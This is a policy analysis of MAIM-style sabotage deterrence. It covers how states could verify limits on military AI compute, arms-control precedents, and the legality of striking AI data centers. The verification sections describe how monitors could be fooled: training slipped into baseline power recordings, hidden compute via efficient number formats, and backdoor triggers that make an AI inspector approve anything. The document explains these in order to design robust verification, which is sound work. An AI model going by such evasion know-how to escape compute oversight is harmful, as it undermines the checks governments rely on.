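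Their reply is right that abandoning MAIM would not let China see into American laboratories. But preparing for sabotage makes mistakes more dangerous, so MAIM's supporters still have to show that states could pick the right target. Heat and size show where a data center is but not what it is being used for, and months of warning help only a state that knows the recursion has started.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand transparency. MIRI finds this circular. A state that threatens to attack when a rival crosses a line must be able to tell when the rival has crossed it, but under this plan it gains that ability only after the threat has worked. A state could avoid this problem by making a threat unrelated to dangerous AI until the rival opened its laboratories, but MIRI knows of no precedent and expects governments to resist what amounts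 to blackmail.

The remaining option is spies. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI will make technical collection cheap but flood analysts with noise and disinformation, so human sources will matter more. One well-placed employee could settle a question that satellite images leave open. But recruiting one takes time, and military work makes a laboratory harder to penetrate because it brings security clearances and counterintelligence officers.

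### A missed bid and a false alarm

A state that judges a rival's project from outside can miss a real bid for superintelligence and act too late or not at all, or it can attack a harmless project. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, an American agency sees China stockpiling chips, concludes that China is surging ahead, and recommends sabotage, when Beijing is only preparing a national cloud service. In his example of a missed bid, American spies fail to detect a powerful new kind of model.

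A state that tries harder to avoid missing a real bid for superintelligence becomes more likely to sabotage a harmless project, and vice versa. How it should balance these two mistakes depends on how bad each would be. Let *p* be the probability that a project is a bid, *M* the harm from missing a real bid, and *F* the harm from sabotaging a harmless project. If sabotage always worked and did no other harm, a state would do better to sabotage a project whenever *p* was greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*).

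If a mistaken attack is as bad as a missed bid, the state should attack only when a bid is more likely than not. If a missed bid is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, the probability the analyst started with. She would then recommend attacking every cluster on her list, and nine out of ten attacks would hit the wrong target. A government that believes a missed bid means permanent subjugation could decide to attack them all without any new evidence.

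The formula overstates the case for attack, since sabotage often fails and a mistaken missile strike on a nuclear power could start a war as bad as the outcome it was meant to prevent. It still helps explain why an escalation ladder is sensible. Quietly corrupting a training run does limited harm if the target is harmless, so a state might do it with only a 25% chance that it has found a real bid. A missile strike requires near certainty, which outside signs are unlikely to provide.

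Military AI makes both false alarms and missed bids more likely. The secrecy around an ordinary targeting program can look like the secrecy around a bid for superintelligence. A government making a real bid could also hide it inside a classified military program, where rivals would already expect guards, unpublished research and chips that no customer uses.

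## Can governments classify their models and still prove restraint?

A government that is not trying to build superintelligence can lower the risk of a mistaken attack on its military AI by helping a rival verify that it keeps to a declared limit. It would have to do this without revealing how its army fights.

By late 2026 a government could prove how many chips a classified site holds, using methods much like those nuclear inspectors have practiced for decades. Proving what the chips are doing is much harder, and researchers have so far tested methods for this mostly on single chips or in simulation.

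### What classification hides

Once a model is on a classified network, outsiders can no longer see which version it is, whether anyone has trained it further on secret data, what tasks it does, how much computing power it uses, or what goes wrong.

The developer may know little more than the public about how the government uses its model. Fortune (2026) reports that Palantir and Amazon Web Services ran the platforms that hosted Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, and that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts. OpenAI's cleared engineers can see more, but they cannot tell outsiders what they learn.

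Outside testers lose the most insight into a model when an army trains it further. The Pentagon plans to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train models on classified data, according to The Decoder. The companies would train a copy of the model in an accredited data center, their staff would need clearances, and the Pentagon would first try the method on unclassified material. A public institute can test the commercial version of a model, but its results may not hold for a copy that was later trained on surveillance reports.

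A rival that wants to know whether it can safely hold back from sabotage needs only some of this:

| What secrecy hides | Does the rival need it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Usually not | A secret model far ahead of the public ones would matter, but training one takes enough computing power to show up under that heading |
| Further training | Only its scale | Adapting a finished model takes far fewer chips than making a new general one |
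| Tasks | Only whether they include automated AI research | Ranking targets or summarizing reports does not start a recursion |
| Computing power | Yes | It limits everything else that could be going on |
| Incidents | Only a loss of control | A model that nobody controls endangers the rival too, while a wrong entry on a target list is the army's own problem |

A government can prove restraint while keeping its target lists, its war plans and the quality of its army's software secret, but only if its rival's red line is an intelligence recursion. A rival that would attack over a large gap in military AI would also want to know how good the classified systems are, and armies are unlikely to reveal that.

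### Declarations and site visits

The simplest check is for a state to declare its sites, the number and type of AI chips in each, and roughly what the chips are used for, and then let inspectors visit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors must confirm both that declared computing is what its owner claims and that there is no undeclared computing, at known sites or hidden ones.

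Counting chips needs no new technology and is fairly compatible with secrecy, because an inspector can count server racks without seeing a screen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests exempting a site from closer checks if it has too few chips, or the wrong kind, for a large training run. Inspectors would confirm the count in person and monitor the site afterward so that nobody could secretly add more chips.

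An army could reassure a rival by keeping its classified sites small. The main weakness is that several small sites might train one model together. A limit would have to cover the sites' total computing power, and inspectors would have to check the links between them.

On-site inspections also show only what is there on the day. The Alva Myrdal Centre for nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University (AMC, 2026) found that inspectors from international institutions use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom treaty parties send to each other. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, keeps cameras and seals in place at declared nuclear sites. AMC thinks AI agreements should likewise rely on continuous monitoring of computing, with on-site inspections as a backup.

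### Records kept by chips

The chips could keep records of what they did between inspectors' visits. Each chip would regularly store a hash of the model it was working on, which is a short string computed from the model's data that changes if the data changes but does not reveal it. The chip would sign each hash with a secret key built into the hardware. Inspectors could later pick a few records at random and ask the owner to show which declared work produced them.

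The hashes don't reveal the work behind them, but answering a challenge means producing that work, which is a trade secret for a commercial laboratory and could include last month's intercepted phone calls for an army. An army would find this hard to accept even if a jointly guarded computer reran the work and deleted it afterward.

Chips cannot yet do all of this. Baker and colleagues note that some of the necessary security features are already common, because companies use them against hackers. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the mechanisms treaties need most, including on-chip meters and proof that a declared training run took place, are still in research and development.

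Another problem is that many of the best chips are American designs, so Chinese inspectors would be relying on records from their rival's hardware. According to a forum post, *If you can't trust, then verify*, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust in decades of arms control, and each trusted only its own.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) try to avoid relying on the chip at all. Their device would sit on the cables between a data center and the outside world and hash everything that passed through. A passive glass splitter would divide the light carrying the hashes, so that the owner could see exactly what the inspectors received. Inspectors would then challenge a random sample of the records. If an owner had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 challenges would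 have about a 96% chance of exposing it.

The device is still a design, though its inventors think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. It is also meant for commercial services, and it catches the results of hidden work as they leave the building, so it might miss results that an army uses inside. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working paper, describes a system that would suit armies better because confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. In principle it needs only existing parts, but foreign inspectors would have to check that the devices were installed and wired correctly, in a building the army may not want them to enter.

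### Tests that separate training from inference

Sensors outside the chip can be used regardless of who made it. Kimpson and colleagues' method for finding training runs in a building's power use needs only a meter on the supply. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, moved the sensor closer, clamping a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded five-second samples of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, and could tell training, inference and other computing apart 97% of the time, even for models that were new to their software. Training stands out mostly because the pattern of current changes when the chip updates the model's weights in each step. Some attempts to disguise training lowered the detection rate, but an extra test for the weight update recovered most of the loss.

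*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detection method that doesn't need examples of cheating. Kimpson recorded the supply current of a chip doing its declared work (answering prompts or sitting idle) and had software flag anything that looked different. During a day of testing, the software caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among the declared work, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in almost nine hours.

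The method depends on the initial recording containing only permitted work. If the owner trains a model while the inspectors are recording, the software learns to treat training as permitted and raises no alarm later. In one test, a minute and a half of training mixed into about half an hour of recordings was enough to hide one kind of run. Inspectors could prevent this at a commercial site by watching what the chips ran, but not at a classified one. The army might run a public model for the recording instead, but the army's real work could then look different enough to set off constant alarms.

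Sensors can also leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have used similar signals to recover a model's design and even the text that a user typed. A meter that reads a whole building's power twice a second would reveal much less than a probe that reads one chip ten million times a second, so an army would have good reason to insist on the meter. But the meter would also show less about what each chip is doing.

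Power readings are weak evidence of how much computing took place. A chip can do the same arithmetic with more or less energy, depending on its settings and the number format, so an owner can run the declared work efficiently and use the energy saved for hidden work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated from tests on Nvidia's A100 chip that in the worst case a power meter could miss hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format. It fell to about 6% with every extra restriction they considered, but these included the right to rerun the declared work under the same conditions, which an army would refuse.

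This uncertainty matters much less at a small site. If an army has 1,000 chips in a classified building, in the worst case it could hide the work of 1,160 chips, about 1% of a 100,000-chip cluster. With the same uncertainty at a 100,000-chip site, it could hide an entire frontier training run.

None of these tests can detect automated AI research, which is mostly inference. A rival would have to rely on the chip limit or find some way to see what the models were working on.

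### An inspector that returns only a verdict

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest having an AI do the inspection. It would read the code and commands at the site and report only whether the project keeps to its declared limits. The AI could stay at the site, whereas a human inspector would leave knowing its secrets. They call the idea speculative, and it is the least developed of the checks.

A check protects secrets well if it really answers only yes or no. Each answer carries one bit of information, so daily answers for ten years would total fewer than 4,000 bits, about as much as a short paragraph of text. A written report would be far riskier, since a page of ordinary prose can carry a coded message.

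Deciding who builds the AI inspector is harder, because neither side will trust one built by the other. The visiting side will suspect that the host's inspector always answers "compliant", and the host will suspect that the visitors' inspector is built to spy. Reading the inspector's weights would not resolve these suspicions, because nobody can yet examine a large model and rule out a hidden trigger, such as a phrase that makes it approve whatever follows.

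Nuclear scientists have worked on a version of this problem for decades. A host country wants to prove that an object is a real warhead without revealing its design, so the measuring equipment is behind an information barrier, which processes the secret readings and shows only pass or fail. Inspectors have to trust the barrier, but the parts of a modern digital chip are too small to inspect completely. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) therefore describes a barrier made of simpler analog electronics. In a demonstration, it accepted highly enriched uranium and rejected a fake made of depleted uranium. Chinese scientists have also developed an AI system for checking warheads, according to The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025).

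*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) goes further, describing a method that never measures the secret. The host first prepares detectors with the negative of the image that a genuine warhead would produce. Neutrons then pass through the object under test and add its own image. If the object matches, every detector shows the same total. The inspectors choose at random which detectors to use on which object, including a reference warhead they have picked from an active missile, so a host that prepared detectors with a false image would probably be caught. A uniform result therefore gives the inspectors good reason to believe that the object is genuine.

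No one has a similar physical trick for software, but the two sides could still split the responsibility. The visiting side would build the AI, since it needs the answer to be right. The host needs its secrets to stay in, so it would build the sealed computer that runs the AI, let out a single yes or no, and destroy the memory afterward. The visitors would then need proof that the host had run their AI on the real code. Lawfare describes cryptographic methods for proving that the right program ran on the right data without revealing the data. These methods would not prove that the host had handed over all its data, so it could submit an innocent project and keep another one back. The AI would also have to understand code written by a rival that may have better models and could test many ways of misleading it.

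A neutral body could build the inspector instead. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, found that international institutions play an outsized part in inspections between adversaries, which suggests that their credibility matters. The paper still recommends starting with governments overseeing their own laboratories while an international institution is built.

### What arms inspectors were allowed to see

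Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, the host country told visiting inspectors how many warheads each missile at a base carried. The inspectors chose one missile to check. The host then showed them the front of the missile with the warheads covered, and they counted the covered shapes. START I, signed in 1991, used a similar procedure. It also prohibited the two countries from encrypting most of the data that their missiles sent back during test flights, so each gave up one form of secrecy to make the treaty checkable.

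Inspectors could also use an instrument that measures only what they need to verify. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, which looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25 but carried three warheads instead of one. Inspectors could tell them apart with neutron detectors while the missile was still in its canister. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this case with AI, which has no accepted method for establishing that a system is not dangerous.

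Counting chips is the closest match to counting covered warheads, and the method transfers well. But chips have many more uses than warheads, and a count can't show whether they are being used to draft emails or design the next model. Counting can limit what an army could do in secret, but only the less mature methods can show what it is doing.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, any member can demand a short-notice challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, even if the site's activities are secret. The host may then use managed access, which lets it cover equipment, log off computers, remove papers, and let inspectors enter only a random selection of rooms. It can also limit chemical analysis to checking for banned substances, so that inspectors learn nothing about the site's legal products. If the host refuses access to something, it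 must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' doubts in another way.

Most of these rules would work in a data center. Inspectors could choose server halls at random, with the screens off, and use a test that reported only "training" or "no training". Past training would be harder to detect than past chemical production, because chemicals leave traces on pipes and in soil, while a finished computation leaves only logs that its owner can delete. An AI agreement would therefore need continuous monitoring even if it also allowed surprise visits. Managed access is also less proven than it sounds, since no member demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

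The political conditions behind arms-control verification may carry over to AI less easily than the techniques. AMC scored treaties on how intensive their verification was, and START I and New START scored highest. AMC argues that political symmetry explains this better than the danger of the weapons does, because both superpowers had the same incentive and ability to demand checks from each other. The United States and China are less evenly matched. Beijing has resisted nuclear talks by pointing to its much smaller arsenal, and it could make the same objection to revealing how many AI chips it has.

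Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that verifying AI agreements need not be harder than verifying nuclear ones if states prepare in advance. They would have to develop inspections that protect privacy and set up an incomplete verification system early, so that they could quickly fill its gaps once they had the political will.

### Can secrecy keep a rivalry stable?

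Some secrecy may help keep the peace. War on the Rocks favors limited monitoring that would alert Washington and Beijing to surprises without limiting what either develops, but it warns that each additional assurance may expose strategic information. The state that is behind in military AI has the most to fear from such exposure, because its rival will hesitate to coerce it while unsure how far behind it is. In 1961, American officials said publicly that satellites had found far fewer Soviet long-range missiles than Nikita Khrushchev's boasts implied. Some historians think this helped persuade him to put missiles in Cuba the next year.

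That argument is sound for weapons that deter by threatening retaliation. It fails when a rival might attack to stop a project, because a weak state that seems strong then becomes a target. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an American interrogator that he had let people believe he might have banned weapons partly because he feared looking weak to Iran. This may have helped deter Iran, but it also helped the United States make its case for invading Iraq in 2003. Under MAIM, a Chinese army that hid how little AI it had could provoke the sabotage it wanted to avoid.

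The weaker state can also prove that it has fewer chips than an agreed limit without revealing how many it has. Since 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 megawatts, a site with a 13-megawatt supply cannot run more than about 10,000 of them at full power. Inspectors could check the power line and the backup generators without entering the server halls. If the United States and China both accepted that limit for their classified sites, each would learn that the other was below it without learning whether the other had 900 chips or 9,000.

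## Is a commercial laboratory that serves an army a lawful target?

If inspections fail or never begin, a government might decide to attack a laboratory it suspects. The legality of the attack would depend first on whether the two countries were already at war. In a war, an army may destroy a military objective, and a company's data center can become one through the work it does for the enemy's forces. In peacetime, when most of the sabotage envisaged under MAIM would happen, the United Nations Charter bans the use of force against other states, and a laboratory's military customers do little to change that.

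### The wartime test

Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined the protocol, but the definition binds them as customary law.

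Everything else is a civilian object, and armies may not attack it. There is no list of protected buildings. According to an article in Just Security on civilian infrastructure, calling a site "critical" or "essential" has no legal effect. A data center is protected until it meets both conditions.

Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt apply the definition to data centers in *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, published by Just Security. They think the contribution condition is fairly easy to meet. A data center meets it by processing intelligence, supporting military planning or running military AI, but not by storing personnel files on park rangers. A contract between a company and an army isn't enough, because the building itself must be doing military work or be almost certain to do it later.

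The advantage condition is stricter. An attacker needs a concrete gain, not just the hope that a strike will somehow hurt the enemy. Commanders in doubt must presume that a building is civilian, a rule the Pentagon's Law of War Manual accepts. Klonowska and Schmitt argue that how much doubt an attacker may tolerate depends partly on the value of the target and on how many civilians would suffer if the attacker were wrong.

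### When civilians share the building

An attack on a military objective can still be illegal. The attacker must not go ahead if the expected harm to civilians and their property is excessive compared with the military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions to reduce that harm, such as using a different weapon.

These rules are hard to apply to a data center that serves both banks and an army. Most lawyers accept that military use of part of a building can make the whole building a military objective, but they disagree about whether to count the civilian servers inside separately when judging whether the harm is excessive. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts them. The United States and Israel do not, at least if an attacker cannot hit one part without damaging the rest.

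Suppose 2% of the servers in a building help an air force choose targets and the other 98% serve banks and shops. On the American view, the loss of the 98% does not in itself count against a strike, though the attacker must still consider people in and around the building. On the ICRC's view, that loss could make a missile strike illegal, and the attacker would have to use a narrower method, such as hacking the air force's servers, if one would work. The American view therefore gives foreign armies more freedom to bomb American data centers.

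Both views require attackers to consider indirect physical harm they can foresee, such as deaths in a hospital that loses its records. Inconvenience, such as that of customers in Dubai who could not open their banking apps, does not count. Indirect harm is hard to foresee. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) notes that a 2021 fire at one French data center took down more than 3.6 million web pages, and few outsiders could have listed in advance who relied on them.

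The defending state must also take feasible precautions to protect its civilians, which here means keeping military computing apart from civilian services. South Korea built a separate center for sensitive defense documents, and a North Korean attack on it did not affect civilian services. Microsoft reserves two cloud regions, in Iowa and Virginia, for the Pentagon. But Israel argues that state-owned centers alone could not give it the computing power that big technology companies offer. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026), a Lawfare article by four Mayer Brown lawyers, says that many companies cannot yet separate military work from civilian services.

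The duty covers only what is practicable, so a state that mixes the two is not necessarily breaking the law. Even if it is, the attacker must still obey the rules on proportionality and precautions. Separation also has a disadvantage for the army, because a building used only for military work is the easiest kind to attack lawfully.

### Does paying for a war make an industry a target?

The United States interprets "military action" more broadly than most countries do. Under its Law of War Manual, an effective contribution to an enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability" is enough, so the term can cover an industry that pays for the war. American lawyers trace the idea to the Union army's destruction of Confederate cotton, which the South sold to buy arms. American aircraft bombed the Islamic State's oil trade and cash stores in 2015 and 2016 on similar reasoning.

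The ICRC and many scholars reject this because they think the link between an export industry and the fighting is too remote, and that the argument would expose almost any profitable business to attack. A study group of the International Law Association, a body of legal scholars, requires "a proximate nexus between the object and the fighting". Under the American manual, the contribution need not be direct or proximate. Defenders of the American position reply that cutting off an enemy's money can end a war sooner and with fewer deaths.

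Applying the American doctrine to frontier laboratories is uncomfortable for Washington. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats AI's share of the economy as a measure of national strength. If AI becomes a main source of American wealth, an enemy that accepted the doctrine could argue that a data center running only a consumer chatbot sustains the war. Under the narrower reading, that data center is plainly civilian.

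### Iran's justification and its lists of companies

Iranian state television linked the March 1 strikes on Amazon sites to the sites' role in supporting the enemy's "military and intelligence activities". Klonowska and Schmitt quote the statement as saying that Iran attacked "to identify" that role, and they object that an attacker has to establish what a building does before bombing it. The Intercept (2026) reports that the purpose was to highlight the role, which would imply that Iran thought it already knew what the sites did. The difference may be due to translation, so the statement is weak evidence of what Iran's commanders believed.

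Hickey and colleagues report a more specific claim, that the American military used the centers for intelligence analysis and war simulations. There is no public evidence for it. American rules generally require cloud contractors to keep Pentagon data inside the United States or on Pentagon premises, unless an official authorizes an exception. The claim could still be true, because AI that supports fast-moving operations works better when the computers are nearby.

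The threats then widened from buildings to companies. On March 11 an Iranian list named dozens of regional sites as "enemy technology infrastructure". Truthdig's *Bombs Over Big Tech* counts 29 offices and data centers belonging to IBM, Palantir, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Google and Oracle and attributes the list to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Intercept attributes it to Tasnim, a quasi-official news agency, so the list may not have been a formal military announcement.

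On March 31 the Guards threatened to attack 18 companies the next day. They reportedly said on April 1 that American technology companies were "the main element in designing and tracking assassination targets", and that from then on the main institutions behind such operations would be "our legitimate targets". The Guards told employees and people living nearby to keep away. Asia Society notes that the Emirati company G42 was the only non-American company they named.

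This justification fails the Article 52(2) test, because the Guards listed companies and the test applies to objects. Nvidia's chips may run targeting software in Virginia, but that does not make an Nvidia sales office in Dubai a military objective. Some buildings on the lists might qualify individually, and Iran would have to show which ones. Truthdig also suggests that Iran may simply have wanted to destroy expensive property. Economic loss alone is not a military advantage on the usual reading of the law, although the American war-sustaining doctrine would give Iran some basis for arguing otherwise.

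American and Israeli forces may have fought the same way. According to SMEX, which cites civil society groups, they struck at least two data centers in Tehran, one reportedly linked to the Guards. Such a link would be a stronger reason for attack than a company's name on a list, if it concerned what the building was used for.

### The Stanley declaration

In a written declaration under oath on June 15, 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that the continued availability of xAI's Grok was "a matter of paramount national security". He listed Grok's uses in the Maven Smart System as targeting, intelligence, readiness and recruitment. These statements cover much of what an enemy would want to prove to argue that xAI is a lawful target.

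According to Utility Dive, Stanley also stated that xAI uses its Colossus 2 supercomputer to train and upgrade the Grok models, including the ones the Pentagon uses. He warned that if the site lost power, the department's ability "to meet its national security mission and keep pace with adversaries will be impaired". He said computing capacity for running AI models should be seen "not merely as commercial infrastructure, but as a long-term strategic tool". An enemy's lawyer would consider the use of Colossus 2 under the contribution condition and the predicted impairment under the advantage condition.

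The best-known line from Stanley's declaration is the least reliably sourced. On Line Opinion's *Grok AI and the new era of AI-enabled warfare* quotes him as calling xAI's ability to run huge data centers "as foundational to our modern defense posture as traditional munitions production". The Justice Department quotes other parts of the declaration in *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) but not this comparison, and The Debrief (2026), which quotes Stanley at greater length, does not include it either. The comparison fits his other statements but needs a better source. On Line Opinion also paraphrases it as a demand that data centers get the same priority as munitions plants in future conflicts, which goes beyond the quoted words.

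Government lawyers overstated the declaration too. Where Stanley credited the Maven system with the 2,000 strikes on Iran, the Justice Department's memorandum credited Grok.

The filing's purpose explains some of this language. The NAACP, the civil rights organization, had sued xAI under the Clean Air Act for powering the site with 27 gas turbines without a permit. The government wanted the judge to dismiss the case, so it had reason to describe xAI as indispensable. It also argued that the court had no power to review its reasons, so its request did not depend on proving them. The NAACP asked the judge to strike the intervention, according to MLex's *US defends right to intervene in NAACP's xAI air pollution lawsuit*.

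The declaration is still unusually good evidence for an attacker, because a senior official swore to what a private data center does for an army, which an enemy normally has to guess. But he said only that Colossus 2 trained the models, not that it was running Grok for Maven. A statement made in June also could not settle what the building would be doing at the time of an attack months later.

### A cloud region with a few military customers

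A cloud region contains many buildings, and only those used for military work can qualify as military objectives. A building where an army runs targeting software meets the contribution condition, but one that holds only its payroll probably does not.

Lawyers disagree about how much an attacker has to know. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute in The Hague told The Intercept that legality depends on whether "the specific facility, at the specific moment" is serving military operations. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told it that a center used solely or primarily for military purposes is targetable, and that this includes one supporting the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, the program through which the Pentagon buys cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Taken literally, his remark could cover a commercial building that does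 a little work under the contract, while Klonowska and Schmitt would want to know what that work is.

Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told Euronews (2026) that the Amazon site Iran struck was very likely purely civilian, so attacking it was unlawful. Klonowska and Schmitt agree that the attack was unlawful if the site had no military use, but they reach no verdict because the facts are not public. Iran could not easily have known those facts either. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that even cloud providers often cannot tell what their customers are doing.

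Even if a few customers run military AI in the building, an attacker might gain little, because cloud companies keep copies of data and software elsewhere. Klonowska and Schmitt think a strike would still offer a definite but limited advantage. That could be enough on the American view, provided few people were nearby. Destroying thousands of civilian servers for such a small gain would probably be excessive on the ICRC's view.

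### A cluster that trains a government model

Training clusters are more exposed to lawful attack. Kalpouzos thinks a facility could become a lawful target if it is currently training a language model that an army uses in its operations, for example by improving how the model classifies objects. Klonowska and Schmitt add that having trained a model before the army deployed it does not by itself make a data center a target, because destroying the building would no longer affect the war. By that standard, the Amazon site in Indiana that helped train Claude did not become a military objective merely because American forces used Claude against Iran.

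Colossus 2 is a harder case because Stanley described continuing upgrades. While xAI is training a new version of Grok for use in the current war, the site is much like an arms factory. Between such training runs, an attacker would have to show that the site's future military use was close to certain.

The Pentagon's manual says the military advantage from an attack "need not be immediate", which would cover a model that reaches soldiers next year. But the ICRC's commentary on the protocol rules out attacks that offer only "potential or indeterminate advantages", and destroying a model that is still in training when the war ends gives the attacker no advantage. A frontier cluster is also less like a bomb factory than like a steel mill that supplies steel for both tanks and cars, since most users of a general model are civilians.

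The proportionality rule protects a training cluster less than it protects a cloud region. Few people depend on a training run from hour to hour, and few staff work in the building. If the cluster also runs a service for customers, a strike would affect more people, but mostly by inconveniencing them. A lawful strike on Colossus 2 is therefore easier to imagine than one on a data center that stores bank records.

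The contribution condition does not match what MAIM's supporters want to stop. A company could be weeks from an intelligence recursion without doing any military work, and its cluster would not meet the condition. An attacker could argue that the government plans to use the resulting superintelligence for war, but the law requires much more than a suspicion about future use. A cluster with no chance of producing superintelligence, however, could be a lawful target because it adapts an old model for an air force.

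### An office and its staff

Most offices of a company that sells to an army are civilian objects. An office might become a lawful target if its staff were running military software from it during a war, but sales, hiring and legal work would not make it one.

Whether or not the laboratory is a lawful target, its private employees are generally civilians, who lose protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Hickey and colleagues set out the ICRC's three requirements for direct participation. The person's act must be likely to harm an enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people or damage protected objects. There must be a direct causal link between the act and the harm. The act must also be specifically designed to help one side at the other's expense.

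Hickey and colleagues warn that an aggressive adversary could apply these words to engineers who take part in offensive cyber operations, write software for them, or refine AI models that identify targets. The ICRC's guidance would exclude most of these engineers, because it treats designing and producing weapons as support for the general war effort unless the work is an integral part of a specific operation. On that reading, an engineer who improves Grok's ability to recognize vehicles in satellite images is a civilian, while one who helps an officer break into an enemy's air defense network is probably taking a direct part in hostilities.

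Some laboratory employees now work close to that line, including OpenAI's cleared engineers and the Anthropic staff reportedly placed inside the National Security Agency. In a war, an enemy would have to know what each of them was doing. Usually it would not, and the presumption of civilian status should then protect them.

Working inside a military objective does not make someone a lawful target, but an army may attack the building with civilians inside as long as their expected deaths are not excessive. A warning to leave, like Iran's, can help an attacker meet the duty to take precautions, but it does not turn an ordinary office into a military objective. People who ignore the warning remain civilians.

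### The law on peacetime sabotage

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. The main exceptions are force authorized by the Security Council and self-defense against an armed attack, which Article 51 preserves. The law of armed conflict adds no exception. It applies to attackers and victims alike once fighting starts, and a building's status as a military objective never justifies starting the fighting.

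The steps on MAIM's escalation ladder have different legal positions. The table gives this reference's own assessment, and governments dispute much of it.

| Act in peacetime | Likely status under international law | What might justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | No general ban, though it breaks the target country's laws | Usually needs no justification |
| Secretly spoiling a training run | Many governments would call it a violation of sovereignty; Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule for cyber operations | A response to an earlier illegal act |
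| A cyberattack that destroys chips or power equipment | Most experts would call it a use of force | Self-defense, or Security Council approval |
| A missile or drone strike on a data center | A use of force, and almost certainly an armed attack | Self-defense, or Security Council approval |

Physical damage is the clearest dividing line for cyberattacks. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, treats an operation with effects like those of a conventional attack as a use of force. Some of its experts thought Stuxnet, the worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, was serious enough to count as an armed attack. The legal status of an attack that shuts a laboratory down for a month without breaking anything is much more contested.

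Governments have also agreed since 2015 on norms against cyber operations that damage infrastructure serving the public, but Hickey and colleagues note that these are not binding. The norms would cover a cloud region that supports hospitals more clearly than a cluster that only trains models.

Self-defense is the best argument for a state that bombs a superintelligence project, but it is weak. Many states accept that a country may strike first when an attack on it is imminent. Some lawyers would also allow a strike at the last moment when defense would still work, which seems close to MAIM's reasoning about a recursion, but even they require the other side to be committed to an attack. A company that starts a recursion to make better products has not decided to attack anyone, and its government may not have decided anything.

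The precedents are mixed. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor and said it was defending itself against a future nuclear bomb. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike. In June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites and claimed collective self-defense with Israel, which was already fighting Iran. Hendrycks and Khoja may be right that norms can change, but under existing norms a dangerous research program is not an armed attack.

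Even a missile strike launched in peacetime would have to meet the wartime test for a lawful target. Klonowska and Schmitt conclude that Iran's bombardment itself started armed conflicts with the Emirates and Bahrain, which brought the law of armed conflict into force. China would be in the same position if it struck an American laboratory. It would have to justify using force at all, and also show that the laboratory was a military objective. The laboratory's work for the military might help China meet the second requirement, but not the first.

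The UN Charter bans threats of force, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that a threat is illegal whenever using that force in the same circumstances would be. A government would therefore probably break the Charter just by announcing that it would bomb any data center where a recursion began. Threatening to spy or to spoil a training run is not a threat of force, so MAIM's milder steps are easier to defend in public.

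A treaty could widen the legal options short of force. A state that is the victim of an illegal act may respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal, don't involve force, and aim to make the other side comply. No treaty currently bans superintelligence, so a state that starts recursive self-improvement does nothing illegal that a rival could respond to in this way. If the United States and China agreed to a ban and one of them broke it, the other could lawfully respond with some kinds of cyber sabotage, but not with missiles.

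## Would sabotaging AI infrastructure that an army uses start a war?

A government that finds its AI cluster sabotaged will care more about the attacker's intent than about whether the sabotage was legal. A rival may have tampered with the cluster only to slow the training of a frontier model. But if an air force also uses the cluster to choose targets, its generals may think the rival is about to attack.

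### Entanglement in nuclear command

This problem is called entanglement, and it also made Ukraine's raid on Russia's dual-purpose bombers risky. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) describes several forms. Some Chinese missiles come in nuclear and conventional versions that look alike, and some ports host both nuclear-armed and conventionally armed submarines. The closest parallel to AI infrastructure is the dual-use command system, which includes the radars, satellites and communication links that a state uses to watch for attacks and give orders. For example, American early-warning satellites watch for nuclear missiles and also help defenses intercept conventional ones.

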